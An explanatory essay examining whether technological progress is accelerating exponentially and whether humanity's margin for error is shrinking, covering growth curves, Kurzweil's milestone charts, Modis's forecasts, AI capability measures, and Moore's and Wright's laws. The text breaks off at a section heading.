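# Whether technological progress is accelerating exponentially, and whether the margin for error is shrinking

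## The claim and the terms it uses

Accelerating change is the idea that technology improves faster as it advances. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg defines it as exponential or faster-than-exponential growth of technology, with linked economic growth and social change. He lists it first among nine meanings of "technological singularity". The mathematician John von Neumann spoke of the "ever accelerating progress of technology" in the 1950s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil turned the idea into a general law in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001).

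People often add a second claim, that humanity has less room for error as technology becomes more powerful. The forum essay *Our Relationship With Knowledge* argues that new knowledge helps people find more knowledge, so new powers arrive in greater number, at greater scale and at shorter intervals, while human maturity develops at a "glacial pace". Its main example is nuclear weapons. The great powers have to manage their stockpiles successfully every day for as long as the stockpiles exist, and the old approach of fixing mistakes after making them no longer works.

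Broken into steps, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. It is possible to measure technological progress.
2. By that measure, progress has been accelerating.
3. It will go on accelerating.
4. More powerful technology makes the worst possible mistake larger.
5. The ability to notice, stop and absorb mistakes grows more slowly than the worst mistake does.
6. So the margin for error shrinks.

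Premises 1 to 3 describe a curve, while premises 4 and 5 concern damage and repair. Either group can be true while the other is false. If technology advanced by the same amount every decade, the margin would still shrink under premises 4 and 5, but at a steadier pace. The essay's leading example, nuclear arsenals, does not depend on acceleration, because the arsenals would still need faultless management even if technology stopped advancing tomorrow. Sandberg describes a similar case, which he calls a linear takeover, in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises by the same amount each year until it passes human intelligence.

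*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes the reverse case, in which premise 2 is true and premise 5 is false. If every historical process accelerated uniformly, history would follow the same course, only faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the real world is different, because human thinking, learning and conversation are hard to speed up and many institutions keep rigid schedules. To convey the effect, they imagine the technological change of 1925 to 2025 happening to people who are awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, and they expect such people to make more major blunders. They do not claim that faster progress would be worse overall.

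Other doubts apply only to premises 4 and 5. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Our Relationship With Knowledge* objected that information "can eliminate risks as well as create them". If enough new knowledge reduces risk, as a vaccine does, the margin could widen while technology accelerates. Premise 5 also needs its own measurement, which is probably harder to make than the one for premise 1 because it compares the growth of possible damage with the growth of society's capacity to contain it.

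### Shapes of growth

In the formulas below, X is the quantity of interest and t is the number of equal periods that have passed.

Linear growth adds the same amount in each period, so after t periods X = a + bt, where a is the starting value and b the amount added. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in each period, so X = X₀(1 + p)^t, where X₀ is the starting value and p the growth rate. Its doubling time, the time X takes to double at its current growth rate, is constant and equals ln 2 / ln(1 + p). At 10 percent a year, X doubles about every 7.3 years, whatever its starting value.

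In super-exponential growth, the doubling time gets shorter. Some super-exponential formulas give a finite value at every date, but the formula for hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date. The standard example is X = C/(T − t), where C is a positive constant. As t approaches the date T, the denominator approaches zero and X grows without limit.

An S-curve, or logistic curve, starts out nearly exponential and then levels off beneath a ceiling K. Its formula is X = K/(1 + Ae^(−kt)), where k is the growth rate while X is tiny and A depends on the starting value. The growth rate at any moment is k(1 − X/K), so it falls linearly from k toward zero as X approaches K.

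The table starts each shape at 1.

| Shape | Example | t = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 + t | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Exponential | 2^t | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Super-exponential, always finite | 2^(t²/4) | 1 | 1.19 | 2 | 4.76 | 16 | 76.1 | 512 |
| Hyperbolic | 6/(6 − t) | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 6 | no value |
| S-curve, ceiling 32 | 32/(1 + 31 × 2^(−t)) | 1 | 1.94 | 3.66 | 6.56 | 10.89 | 16.25 | 21.56 |

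The hyperbolic row grows slowly for most of its length. After five periods it has only caught up with the linear row, and the exponential row is more than five times higher. But it overtakes every other row in the table before the sixth period ends, because its doubling time keeps shrinking. It takes three periods to get from 1 to 2, one and a half to get from 2 to 4, and three quarters of a period to get from 4 to 8. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many of them fit into six periods.

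Sandberg discusses one equation, X′ = gX^φ, that covers several of these shapes. X is the stock of technology, X′ is its gain per unit of time, g is a constant, and the exponent φ (phi) is how strongly the existing stock helps to produce more. Growth is linear when φ = 0, because the stock gives no help, and exponential when φ = 1, because the gain is proportional to the stock. When φ is above 1, X goes to infinity at a finite date, and φ = 2 gives the hyperbola in the table.

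A small change in an equation can determine whether that date exists. In one of Sandberg's pairs of equations, X′ = (1 + log X)X, X grows very fast but always stays finite. If the logarithm is squared, X becomes infinite after about 1.57 units of time.

Mathematicians call such a date a finite-time singularity. The formula divides by zero at that date, but this does not mean that anything infinite will happen. Sandberg compares it to the singularities in theories of gravity, which mark where those theories stop applying. He thinks a singularity in a growth model probably means that growth will change character before that date, or that factors outside the model will start to matter.

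### Two meanings of "accelerating"

A quantity that starts at 100 and grows by 10 percent a year gains 10 in the first year, 11 in the second, 12.1 in the third and 13.3 in the fourth. It is accelerating in the everyday sense, because the yearly gains rise, but not in the sense economists usually mean, because the growth rate stays at 10 percent.

Both usages appear in the literature, sometimes in the same work. Sandberg lists plain exponential growth among his definitions of accelerating change, but in a later footnote about an economic model with a roughly constant growth rate, he remarks that the constancy contradicts the claim that innovation and growth have been accelerating. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) uses the stricter sense, in which growth has "accelerated" when its percentage rate has risen, and a steady percentage is "constant" growth.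 Kurzweil speaks of "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially. "Accelerating exponentially" could therefore describe either a fixed percentage rate or a rapidly rising one.

Whether the S-curve is accelerating depends on the measure chosen. In the table, its gain per period rises from 0.94 in the first period to 5.36 in the fifth, while its growth rate falls from 94 percent to 49 percent. One observer could report acceleration over those five periods and another a slowdown, and both would have done the arithmetic correctly. A linear series can cause a milder version of the same disagreement, since its gains are constant and its percentage growth rate always falls.

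### The shape depends on the unit

The logarithm of an exponential series grows linearly. If X = X₀e^(gt), then ln X = ln X₀ + gt. In the table's exponential row, the base-2 logarithms are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Taking the logarithm changes the unit but leaves the underlying process the same. To test for exponential growth, researchers plot the logarithm against time and read a straight line as exponential growth and an upward bend as super-exponential growth.

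It also means that "progress is exponential" is an incomplete sentence until the speaker names the quantity. AI research supplies a clear case. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale of capability. On that scale the best models improved in roughly a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year. The group then compared the scale with each model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. The two were related by

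time horizon = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58).

The fit was good, though not exact. According to this formula, a gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6 each year. So the same models improved linearly on one scale and exponentially on the other.

Benchmark scores have a third shape. Ho and colleagues assume that a model's score follows an S-curve as capability rises, reaching 50 percent where capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. For example, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, models with capabilities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 would score 2, 12, 50, 88 and 98 percent. Scores flatten near the top because they cannot exceed 100 percent, and this would happen even if the models kept improving at the same pace. Bounded measures such as accuracy therefore cannot settle whether growth is exponential, as Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) note in *Are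 AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. The time horizon has no upper bound, so it can at least register exponential growth if it occurs.

Whether the straight line or the exponential should count as the true picture depends partly on whether the unit has a natural zero. Minutes have one, so a 60-minute task is twice as long as a 30-minute task. The capability scale has no natural zero. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of one benchmark, and their model would fit the data equally well if they added a constant to every value or stretched the whole scale. They rate GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, which looks like a gain of 66 percent, but adding 10 to both scores would make it 9 percent. Percentage growth rates and doubling times are therefore meaningless on this scale.

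Even when a unit has a natural zero, equal steps in it may not be equal steps in what people care about. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for an AI varies with the time a human needs to complete it. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A system whose time horizon went from 3 minutes to 30 had therefore advanced much less than one that went from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both had improved tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

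In *Three Observations*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman describes AI progress in terms of resources, intelligence and value. He asserts that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential". If he is right, a developer that increases its resources exponentially gets linear growth in intelligence and super-exponential growth in value. A critic could then see steady progress in the same models where an enthusiast sees an explosion.

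Outside AI, writers measure progress with a wider range of quantities. Some date milestones, from the first cells to the World Wide Web, and ask whether the gaps between them shorten. The result depends on what they count as a milestone. Others track performance per dollar, for instance the number of instructions per second that a computer costing $1,000 can carry out. Economists look at output, the value of everything a country or the world produces in a year, and Sandberg's survey also covers attempts to infer acceleration from the size of the human population. Productivity is most often measured in this debate as total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital used do not explain. Task length, measured as the time horizon, is the newest of these measures and applies only to AI. These quantities could all follow different curves over the same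 years, so evidence for premise 2 in one of them does not carry over to the rest.

### Margin for error and forecast error

The margin for error is how much worse a mistake could be before society could no longer recover from it. It depends on how severe mistakes are, not how often they happen, so a society could make fewer mistakes every decade and still have less margin if the worst of the remaining ones came closer to being unrecoverable. Many faults do more damage the longer they run, so how much of the margin a mistake uses up also depends on the correction time, which is the time from the start of a fault until somebody notices and stops it.

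Forecast error is the gap between a predicted value and the actual one. Ho and colleagues extended their trend to October 2028 and forecast a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95 percent interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. That interval expresses how far off the forecast might be. It does not measure how much harm an AI system with that time horizon could do by mistake, or whether anyone could repair the harm.

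Forecasting accuracy and room for error can affect each other. Kurzweil argues that most forecasters extend the current pace in a straight line and so underestimate the distant future, and a government that trusted them might prepare too late. But better forecasting does not by itself create room for error, because a government could predict exactly when a new weapon will arrive and still have no defence against it.

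## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and the milestone counts

The American historian Henry Adams proposed a "law of acceleration" almost a century before Kurzweil. In *The Education of Henry Adams*, printed privately in 1907, he measured progress by coal and estimated that the power people obtained from it had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900. In a 1909 essay he tried to date the end of the process. He supposed that the length of each phase of history, in years, is the square root of the length of the phase before it. A 300-year mechanical phase ending in 1900 would then be followed by an electrical phase of about 17 years and a last phase of about 4, which would bring human thought to its limit in 1921. He added that if the mechanical phase ran a century longer, the date would be about 2025.

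### The mechanism

Adams relied on analogies with physics, whereas Kurzweil offered a mechanism, which he applies to both biological evolution and technology. Each stage supplies better tools for making the next one, as when engineers use computers to design faster computers. People also spend more on developing a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. Any one method, which Kurzweil calls a paradigm, eventually reaches its limits, but he expects a new one to take over and keep the overall growth exponential. He counts at least four such shifts in the history of computing.

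He claims both exponential and double-exponential growth, and a small model in his essay shows where each comes from. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V:

V = aW and W′ = bV.

Substituting gives W′ = abW, which is exponential growth at the constant rate ab, or Sandberg's equation with φ = 1. Kurzweil then adds total spending on computing, N, and assumes that it also grows exponentially, as N = e^(nt). Knowledge then follows W′ = abNW, and its growth rate, ab·e^(nt), rises exponentially. These equations lead to the double exponential Kurzweil describes, but the formula he prints for this case mistakenly has t² in the exponent, which would mean a growth rate that rises in a straight line.

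Tools helping people make better tools is not enough to produce either result. If each addition to knowledge helped a little less than the one before, φ would fall below 1 and growth would be slower than exponential. The double exponential also lasts only as long as spending on computing grows exponentially, and that spending cannot outgrow the rest of the economy forever.

### The arithmetic

Kurzweil's best-known numbers rest on his claim that the rate of progress, which he equates with the rate of paradigm shifts, doubles about every decade. By his reckoning, the world will see a century of progress, measured at the 2001 rate, in 25 calendar years, and on the order of 20,000 years of progress over the twenty-first century. The exact figures depend on the method of calculation.

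| How the rate of progress rises | Years of progress in 25 years | Years of progress in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles at the start of each decade | 100 | 20,460 |
| Rises continuously | 67 | 14,760 |
| Doubles at the end of each decade | 50 | 10,230 |

Kurzweil's figures match the first row. Ten years at twice the starting rate, ten at four times and five at eight times make 20 + 40 + 40 = 100 years of progress at the starting rate. For the whole century, the sum is 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460. But this method applies the doubled rate from the first day. If the rate climbs smoothly, progress after t years is (10/ln 2)(2^(t/10) − 1), and a century's worth takes about 30 years instead of 25.

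The discrepancy hardly affects his argument, since 15,000 years of progress would be as startling as 20,000. The choice of curve matters more. Kurzweil says in the same passage that the acceleration is itself growing exponentially, but none of the sums above include this, and a shrinking doubling time would make the total far larger. So the famous figure comes from the milder of his two claims. Even that claim is very strong, because if the rate of progress had always doubled every ten years, each new decade would bring as much progress as all earlier history combined.

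### Plotting the gaps between milestones

Kurzweil charts major events in the history of life and technology to show that paradigm shifts have been speeding up. He plots how long ago each event happened against how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line that runs down towards the present.

A line like this can easily arise because people remember fewer events from the more distant past. Suppose somebody remembers one great event from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000 years ago, one from 100 and one from 10. The gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, which make a straight line on logarithmic axes. This would be true in any era, so a chronicler in the year 1000 who remembered the past in the same way would have found the same shrinking gaps and might have concluded that history was about to reach a climax.

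The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested, in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, that both human memory and history books may give roughly the same amount of space to intervals that double in length as they recede into the past. The period from two to four lifetimes ago would then get about as much room as the period from four to eight. He thinks this could explain why there have always been plenty of prophets who expect the end soon, including Adams with his date of 1921. Schmidhuber raised the same doubt about his own list of milestones. *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007) places the spread of modern humans out of Africa 2⁹ lifetimes before a convergence point around 2040, the first high civilisations 2⁶ lifetimes before it, and the Chinese invention of book printing 2⁴.

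In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by choosing points that fit the curve he wanted. He pointed out that a pessimist could start with Sputnik, go on to the Apollo programme, the space shuttle and the failed Mars missions of the late 1990s, and conclude that space exploration was winding down. Lanier also built an accelerating series out of moral progress. The American Revolution, the Civil War, women's suffrage, the civil rights struggle, the anti-war movement, women's liberation and gay rights follow one another at ever shorter intervals and seem to reach a singularity in about 1969. Lanier believes that these trends were real, but argues that a real trend can seem to accelerate towards a particular date and then lose momentum, run into a limit or give way to something else.

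The writer Kevin Kelly focused on the chart itself in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), an essay on his blog The Technium. He describes how the journalist Kevin Drum extended Kurzweil's line, which had stopped 30 years short of the present. The extended line put the singularity at the moment Drum drew it. Kelly argues that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and found the singularity happening then. He is right about this kind of chart, because its horizontal axis counts backwards from the chart-maker's present, so the line will always end there. Kelly also says that any exponential curve looks nearly vertical at its right-hand end, wherever one stops drawing. That is also true, but it shows only that no date on an exponential curve is special, not that the growth is an illusion.

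In his *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), Kurzweil agreed that a straight line can't be extended when the time axis is logarithmic, and he called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He wrote that the charts were only meant to show that there had been acceleration. He also denied that he was predicting infinite growth. By "singularity" he means something like the event horizon of a black hole, a boundary that is hard to see past. In his view, exponential growth is smooth but can still transform the world once it reaches a certain level. When the early internet grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it again doubled three times, from 10 million to 80 million, and the effects were far greater.

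The reply deals with Kelly's objection to forecasting from the chart, because Kurzweil no longer uses it to forecast anything. But he still claims that there has been acceleration, and the chart would show the same pattern without any acceleration if people remembered fewer events from the more distant past. Plotting time on an ordinary scale, as he recommends, would not remove the problem, since the gaps between the listed events would still shrink. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept 2029 as his date for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. He stated the law there mainly for information technologies, whose prices researchers can track without a list of great events.

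### Whether more lists would help

Kurzweil also answered the charge of picking his own points by using other people's. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) plots fifteen lists of milestones together. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis wrote in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that fourteen of the lists came from two of his own articles, and that the fifteenth was an average of thirteen of the others. He considered two of the fourteen not to be independent. The biochemist Paul Boyer had supplied one of them without dates, so Modis had added the dates himself. The other was Modis's own list, which he had drawn up after studying the rest. Only one list, the astronomer Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar", gave dates for the whole period from the Big Bang to the present.

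Even if Kurzweil's fifteen lists had been compiled independently, averaging them would reduce random errors by a factor of almost four, the square root of fifteen, but would not reduce a bias that all the compilers shared. If each compiler knew the last century better than the century before it, the average would show fewer milestones further back in time, just as the individual lists do.

Lists from different periods would make a better test than many lists from one. If writers in 1500 and 1800 also listed milestones that grew closer together toward their own time, memory would be the more likely explanation. If their lists already pointed to a climax around the twenty-first century, the acceleration would probably be real. The lists Modis collected cannot settle this, because they were all written within a few decades of one another.

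The lists also probably do not measure technological progress. They include mass extinctions, the fall of Rome, the Second World War and the Cold War, so at best they count turning points. The last entry in Sagan's calendar includes humanity acquiring the means to destroy itself. Boyer ended his list with two future milestones: human activities devastate other species and the environment, and then humans disappear. Modis left both out of his analysis as "futuristic".

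### Modis's milestones and forecasts

Modis had compiled his data for a different purpose, which was to find out whether change would go on accelerating. For *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he combined thirteen lists containing 302 dates. The dates often differed between lists. Those for the control of fire ranged from 230,000 to 1.3 million years ago, and one list dated the invention of writing to 40,000 years ago, where most others had about 5,000. Modis sorted the dates into time buckets that were wider further back in time, and he used the cluster in each bucket to define one of 28 "canonical" milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet.

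The buckets are a weak point. Modis says he did not choose their widths arbitrarily, because he could see where the dates clustered. But if each bucket is wider than the next by a similar factor and each supplies one milestone, the gaps between milestones will shrink by roughly that factor whether or not history accelerated.

Modis then converted the gaps into a measure of complexity. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and he assumed that all 28 were equally important. The complexity a milestone adds is then inversely proportional to the gap after it. For example, a milestone followed by a 50-year gap adds ten times as much complexity as one followed by a 500-year gap. Modis never measured complexity directly, so his results describe the gaps between dates.

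Modis fitted two curves to these values, using each milestone's number in the sequence, rather than its date, as the measure of time. One was an exponential, and the other was a bell-shaped curve that corresponds to the growth rate of an S-curve, which he regards as the natural form of all growth. The bell-shaped curve fitted better, with a confidence level of 70 percent against 30, but he wrote in 2006 that there were too many uncertainties "to take these fits seriously". He also had a common-sense reason for rejecting the exponential. It implied that the next gaps between milestones would last 13.4, 6.3, 3.0 and 1.4 years, each a little less than half as long as the one before. Such gaps add up to only about 25 years, so infinitely many milestones would occur by about 2020. A series that is exponential in milestone number is therefore hyperbolic in calendar time. The bell-shaped curve instead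 predicted gaps of 38, 45 and 69 years, with change at its fastest in about 1990.

The choice between the curves depends on the most recent milestones, where the curves diverge but the data are thinnest. Of the twelve outside lists, only Sagan's calendar covered the twentieth century, and its scale was too coarse for recent events. Modis added his own list partly for this reason. It places modern physics at 1900, nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor at 1950, and the internet and the human genome at 1995. These dates do not fit Kurzweil's law either. If the time between paradigm shifts had halved every decade, the gap that began in 1950 would have been about one thirty-second as long as the gap that began in 1900. On Modis's list, the two gaps are 45 and 50 years.

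Eighteen years later, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update* (Modis, 2020) compared the forecasts with events. The exponential fit had implied milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but Modis found none. The bell-shaped fit put the next one at around 2033. (The original article gives 2038 because he had counted the 38 years from 2000 instead of from the internet milestone in 1995.) He took these results as confirmation that the idea of a singularity was unnecessary.

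But Modis himself decided that nothing since 1995 had qualified. Someone who favoured the exponential could have nominated the smartphone, CRISPR gene editing and deep learning. Modis has described a woman who insisted that Facebook was as important as the internet, and he asked whether Thomas Edison, or anyone a thousand years from now, would agree. His latest list, in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), includes social media, but in the same milestone as AI. He dates that milestone to 2023, nineteen years after Facebook opened.

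In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Modis counted the emergence of AI in 2023 as the milestone he had expected in 2033. By his count, the gap after the internet was 28 years, closer to the 38 predicted by his bell-shaped curve than to the 13.4 predicted by the exponential. But the gap was also much shorter than the one before it, although he had forecast that the slowdown would already have started. When he refitted the bell-shaped curve to human milestones only, its peak moved from about 1990 to somewhere between the internet and AI. His turning point has so far moved along with the observer, as Kelly said the singularity does. Modis now expects the next milestone in about 2050.

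The 2025 study draws on 128 dates. Modis wrote to more than 100 Nobel laureates for suggestions, but only a few scientists contributed, with one or two milestones each. He also added 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited. A language model learns from existing writing, so its list probably reproduces any bias in the history books.

Modis himself raised the memory objection in a 2012 book chapter, over the editor's protests, and asked whether on a large scale there might be "no acceleration at all". In 2025 he answered that people do not forget the greatest events, and that his fit depends mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too recent for events of that importance to have been forgotten.

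This addresses forgetting but not grouping. Modis's Renaissance milestone includes the printing press and the scientific method, which took shape over some two centuries, yet he counts the internet and AI separately although they are only 28 years apart. A historian in the year 3000 might well merge the two. Modis's fourteen milestones are also spread almost evenly over powers of ten. Counting back from 2000, three are between 100,000 and a million years old, two between 10,000 and 100,000, three between 1,000 and 10,000, two between 100 and 1,000, and two between 10 and 100. Schmidhuber's memory rule would produce this pattern, but so would a real acceleration that peaks near the present, so the list alone is not evidence for one over the other.

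### The re-analyses by Panov and Korotayev

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a separate series of about 20 turning points, which starts with the origin of life. The social scientist Andrey Korotayev later analysed it alongside the milestones that Modis and Kurzweil had used. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, give a formula for each series. In both, t is the calendar year and the rate is the number of milestones per year:

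Modis–Kurzweil series: rate = 2.054/(2029 − t)

Panov series: rate = 1.886/(2027 − t)

These are hyperbolas, with finite-time singularities in 2029 and 2027. In the first formula, the typical gap between milestones is about 500 years in the year 1000, 63 years in 1900, 17 years in 1995 and a year and a half at the start of 2026. The rate's doubling time also shrinks, from about 65 years in 1900 to 14 in 2001. The 14-year doubling time is fairly close to Kurzweil's ten years. But his 20,000 years of progress require the doubling time to stay at ten years for a century, and the hyperbola has no values after 2029.

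The formula also implies about five milestones between 1995 and the start of 2026, but Modis counts only one. Believers in the hyperbola could again name more candidates, but they would have to find them at an ever faster rate, with several in 2028 alone.

The close agreement between the two series' dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because the series share many events, such as the Cambrian explosion, and their compilers looked back from almost the same moment. The exact date also depends heavily on the last few entries, because moving the singularity by 20 years changes the time since the Renaissance by only about 4 percent. Bellina and colleagues consider it almost impossible to estimate the date reliably. Their own version of the Modis–Kurzweil list places the internet five years before 2020, whereas Modis had placed it five years before 2000. This may be only a labelling slip, but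 20 years is a large shift for a date that supposedly lies within the decade. Other kinds of events give other dates. *Scale relativity and fractal space-time* (2008) reports that a similar method, applied to the main economic crises of Western civilisation since the Neolithic, gave a date of 2080, give or take 30 years.

Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, finds that cosmic development slowed for a few billion years after the Big Bang, while development on Earth sped up. This contradicts Modis's 2002 assumption that acceleration extends through the whole history of the universe.

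Bellina and colleagues also propose a reason why milestones might follow a hyperbola. If new things arise from combinations of existing ones, the number of possible combinations grows very quickly. Three elements allow 7 combinations, ten allow 1,023 and twenty allow more than a million. Only some of these work, and large combinations are harder to achieve than small ones, but under fairly simple assumptions the rate of new milestones still grows hyperbolically. This model is a more exact version of Kurzweil's idea that each stage supplies tools for the next, but it cannot confirm the acceleration because the group fitted it to the same lists of remembered events.

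The model changes the meaning of the singularity. The number of milestones becomes infinite only if the equations treat time as continuous. If innovation proceeds in separate steps, growth is still explosive, but the number of milestones stays finite and the calculation can continue past 2029. Korotayev and Modis both treat the fitted date as a sign that a slowdown must come first. Bellina and colleagues disagree because a real slowdown would come from limits such as scarce resources, which the model doesn't include.

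The same group applied the combination model to US patents. Patent offices date inventions when they register them, so this record does not depend on anyone's memory of what was important. The number of patents grew very rapidly until about 1860 and has grown exponentially since, with no sign of a singularity. The number of distinct technology codes, which examiners use to classify what an invention is made of, grew only linearly up to 1980.

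## How fast individual technologies improve

Price and performance records for a single technology avoid the main problem with lists of great events, which is deciding what counts as a milestone. A researcher can just look up what a watt of solar capacity cost in 1980. Two rules of thumb summarise most of these records. Moore's law relates improvement to time, and Wright's law relates it to the total amount produced.

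### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, predicted that chips would keep getting more complex at a steady rate. His evidence was a graph with five points, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*. Ilkka Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* explains his reasoning. A chip cost about the same to make however many components it held, so adding components lowered the cost of each one, until so many of the finished chips were faulty that the cost rose again. The number of components that minimized the cost per component was about 10 in 1962 and about 50 in 1965. Moore estimated that this number had doubled every year since 1959, and he expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975, sixteen doublings from a single transistor.

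In 1975 Moore changed the doubling time to two years. He also switched, without saying so, from the cheapest chips to the most complex ones. Others later turned the law into a doubling every 18 months, first of transistors, then of processor power, and finally of the computing power that a fixed sum buys. Over twenty years, a quantity that doubles every 12 months grows about a millionfold, one that doubles every 18 months about 10,000-fold, and one that doubles every 24 months about 1,000-fold.

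The two-year version of Moore's law has the best record. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) plots transistor counts from 1970 onwards on a logarithmic scale, where they form a nearly straight line for more than fifty years. The plot doesn't show how much research effort chipmakers needed to sustain that growth.

Researchers now apply the name to any technology whose cost changes by a constant percentage a year:

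cost after t years = starting cost × e^(μt).

The rate μ (mu) is negative if the technology gets cheaper. At μ = −0.10, the cost falls by about 9.5 percent a year, so the amount a dollar buys grows exponentially, doubling about every seven years.

### Wright's law

The engineer Theodore Wright published a different rule in 1936, after studying the cost of aeroplanes. Under Wright's law, the cost of a unit falls by a constant percentage every time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles:

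cost = c × Q^ω.

Here Q is cumulative production, c is a constant and ω (omega) is a negative number that differs between products. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimate that ω is −0.38 for solar modules. Each doubling of cumulative production therefore multiplies the cost by 2^(−0.38), or 0.77, a fall of 23 percent.

The two laws make the same prediction whenever cumulative production grows exponentially, though they seem to give different causes for progress. If Q grows at a rate r, then Q^ω changes at the rate ωr, and Wright's law becomes Moore's law with μ = ωr. For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues measured an r of 0.318. Multiplying this by an ω of −0.38 gives −0.121, the same yearly rate they found when they fitted Moore's law directly.

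Researchers need sharp changes in cumulative production to tell the laws apart, but these are rare because even a large change in one year's output has a small effect on the total. Suppose an industry has made a million units and normally makes 100,000 a year. If a recession halves its output, cumulative production still grows by 5 percent that year instead of 10.

Lafond and colleagues tested both laws on 51 products by forecasting costs from past dates and comparing the forecasts with actual costs. The two laws' errors were usually similar in size and in the same direction. Wright's law did slightly better, mainly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. Its forecasts also had the advantage of using actual future production figures, which real forecasters don't have.

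Even when Wright's law fits the data well, production may not be causing the improvement. American milk production grew by less than 1 percent a year, so its cumulative total would take about a century to double. When fitted to the milk data, Wright's law implies that each doubling makes dairy farming about six times better. It is more likely that farming improved for other reasons while output grew slowly, although Lafond and colleagues attribute part of the extreme value to how they estimated production before their records begin. Lower prices can also cause higher production, because they usually increase sales.

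The difference matters to a government deciding whether to subsidise solar panels. If Wright's law describes a cause, buying more panels now makes later ones cheaper, whereas under a strict Moore's law they would get cheaper on the same schedule anyway. Wright's law also limits how long an exponential trend can last, because costs fall exponentially only while cumulative production grows exponentially. Once a market is full and yearly output levels off, cumulative production takes longer and longer to double, and the yearly percentage improvement shrinks.

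### Coal, nuclear power and solar modules

No single rate applies to technology in general. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compares three ways of producing electricity. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. The cost of nuclear electricity has generally risen two- or threefold since the first commercial plant opened in 1956. A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 it cost $0.82, a fall by a factor of about 2,330.

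The comparison is not quite fair, because the coal figure covers only fuel, the nuclear figure covers electricity from whole plants, and the solar figure leaves out installation and storage, which have fallen in cost more slowly than modules. Some of the rise in nuclear costs also paid for safety. But these differences are small compared with a factor of 2,330.

Even the solar series does not support acceleration. The price fell 2,330-fold over 57 years, an average of about 13 percent a year, but since 1980 it has fallen only about 10 percent a year, so the average before 1980 must have been about 17 percent. The comparison is rough because the 1956 price predates the first practical use of solar cells, on the Vanguard I satellite in 1958, but it suggests that the price took longer to halve after 1980.

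The next table converts some of Farmer and Lafond's estimates into halving times.

| Technology | Years of data | Yearly fall in cost | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 57% | 10 months |
| Hard disks | 20 | 44% | 14 months |
| Transistors | 38 | 39% | 17 months |
| Solar modules | 34 | 10% | 7 years |
| Danish wind turbines | 20 | 4% | 17 years |
| Primary aluminium | 40 | 2% | 35 years |

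Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, report a similar spread, from 3 to 65 percent improvement a year, and offer an explanation. In their model, inventors combine existing ideas into new ones, which makes the stock of ideas grow exponentially for every technology. Technologies differ in how easily they can use those ideas. When a machine's parts strongly affect one another, improving one often requires changing several others, so many promising ideas fail. Designers can divide a computer chip into fairly independent pieces, but they have less freedom with machines that carry a lot of power, because the parts have to match one another and get rid of waste heat. Technologies also differ in how much they gain from a change of scale, such as making a transistor smaller.

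### A century of information technology

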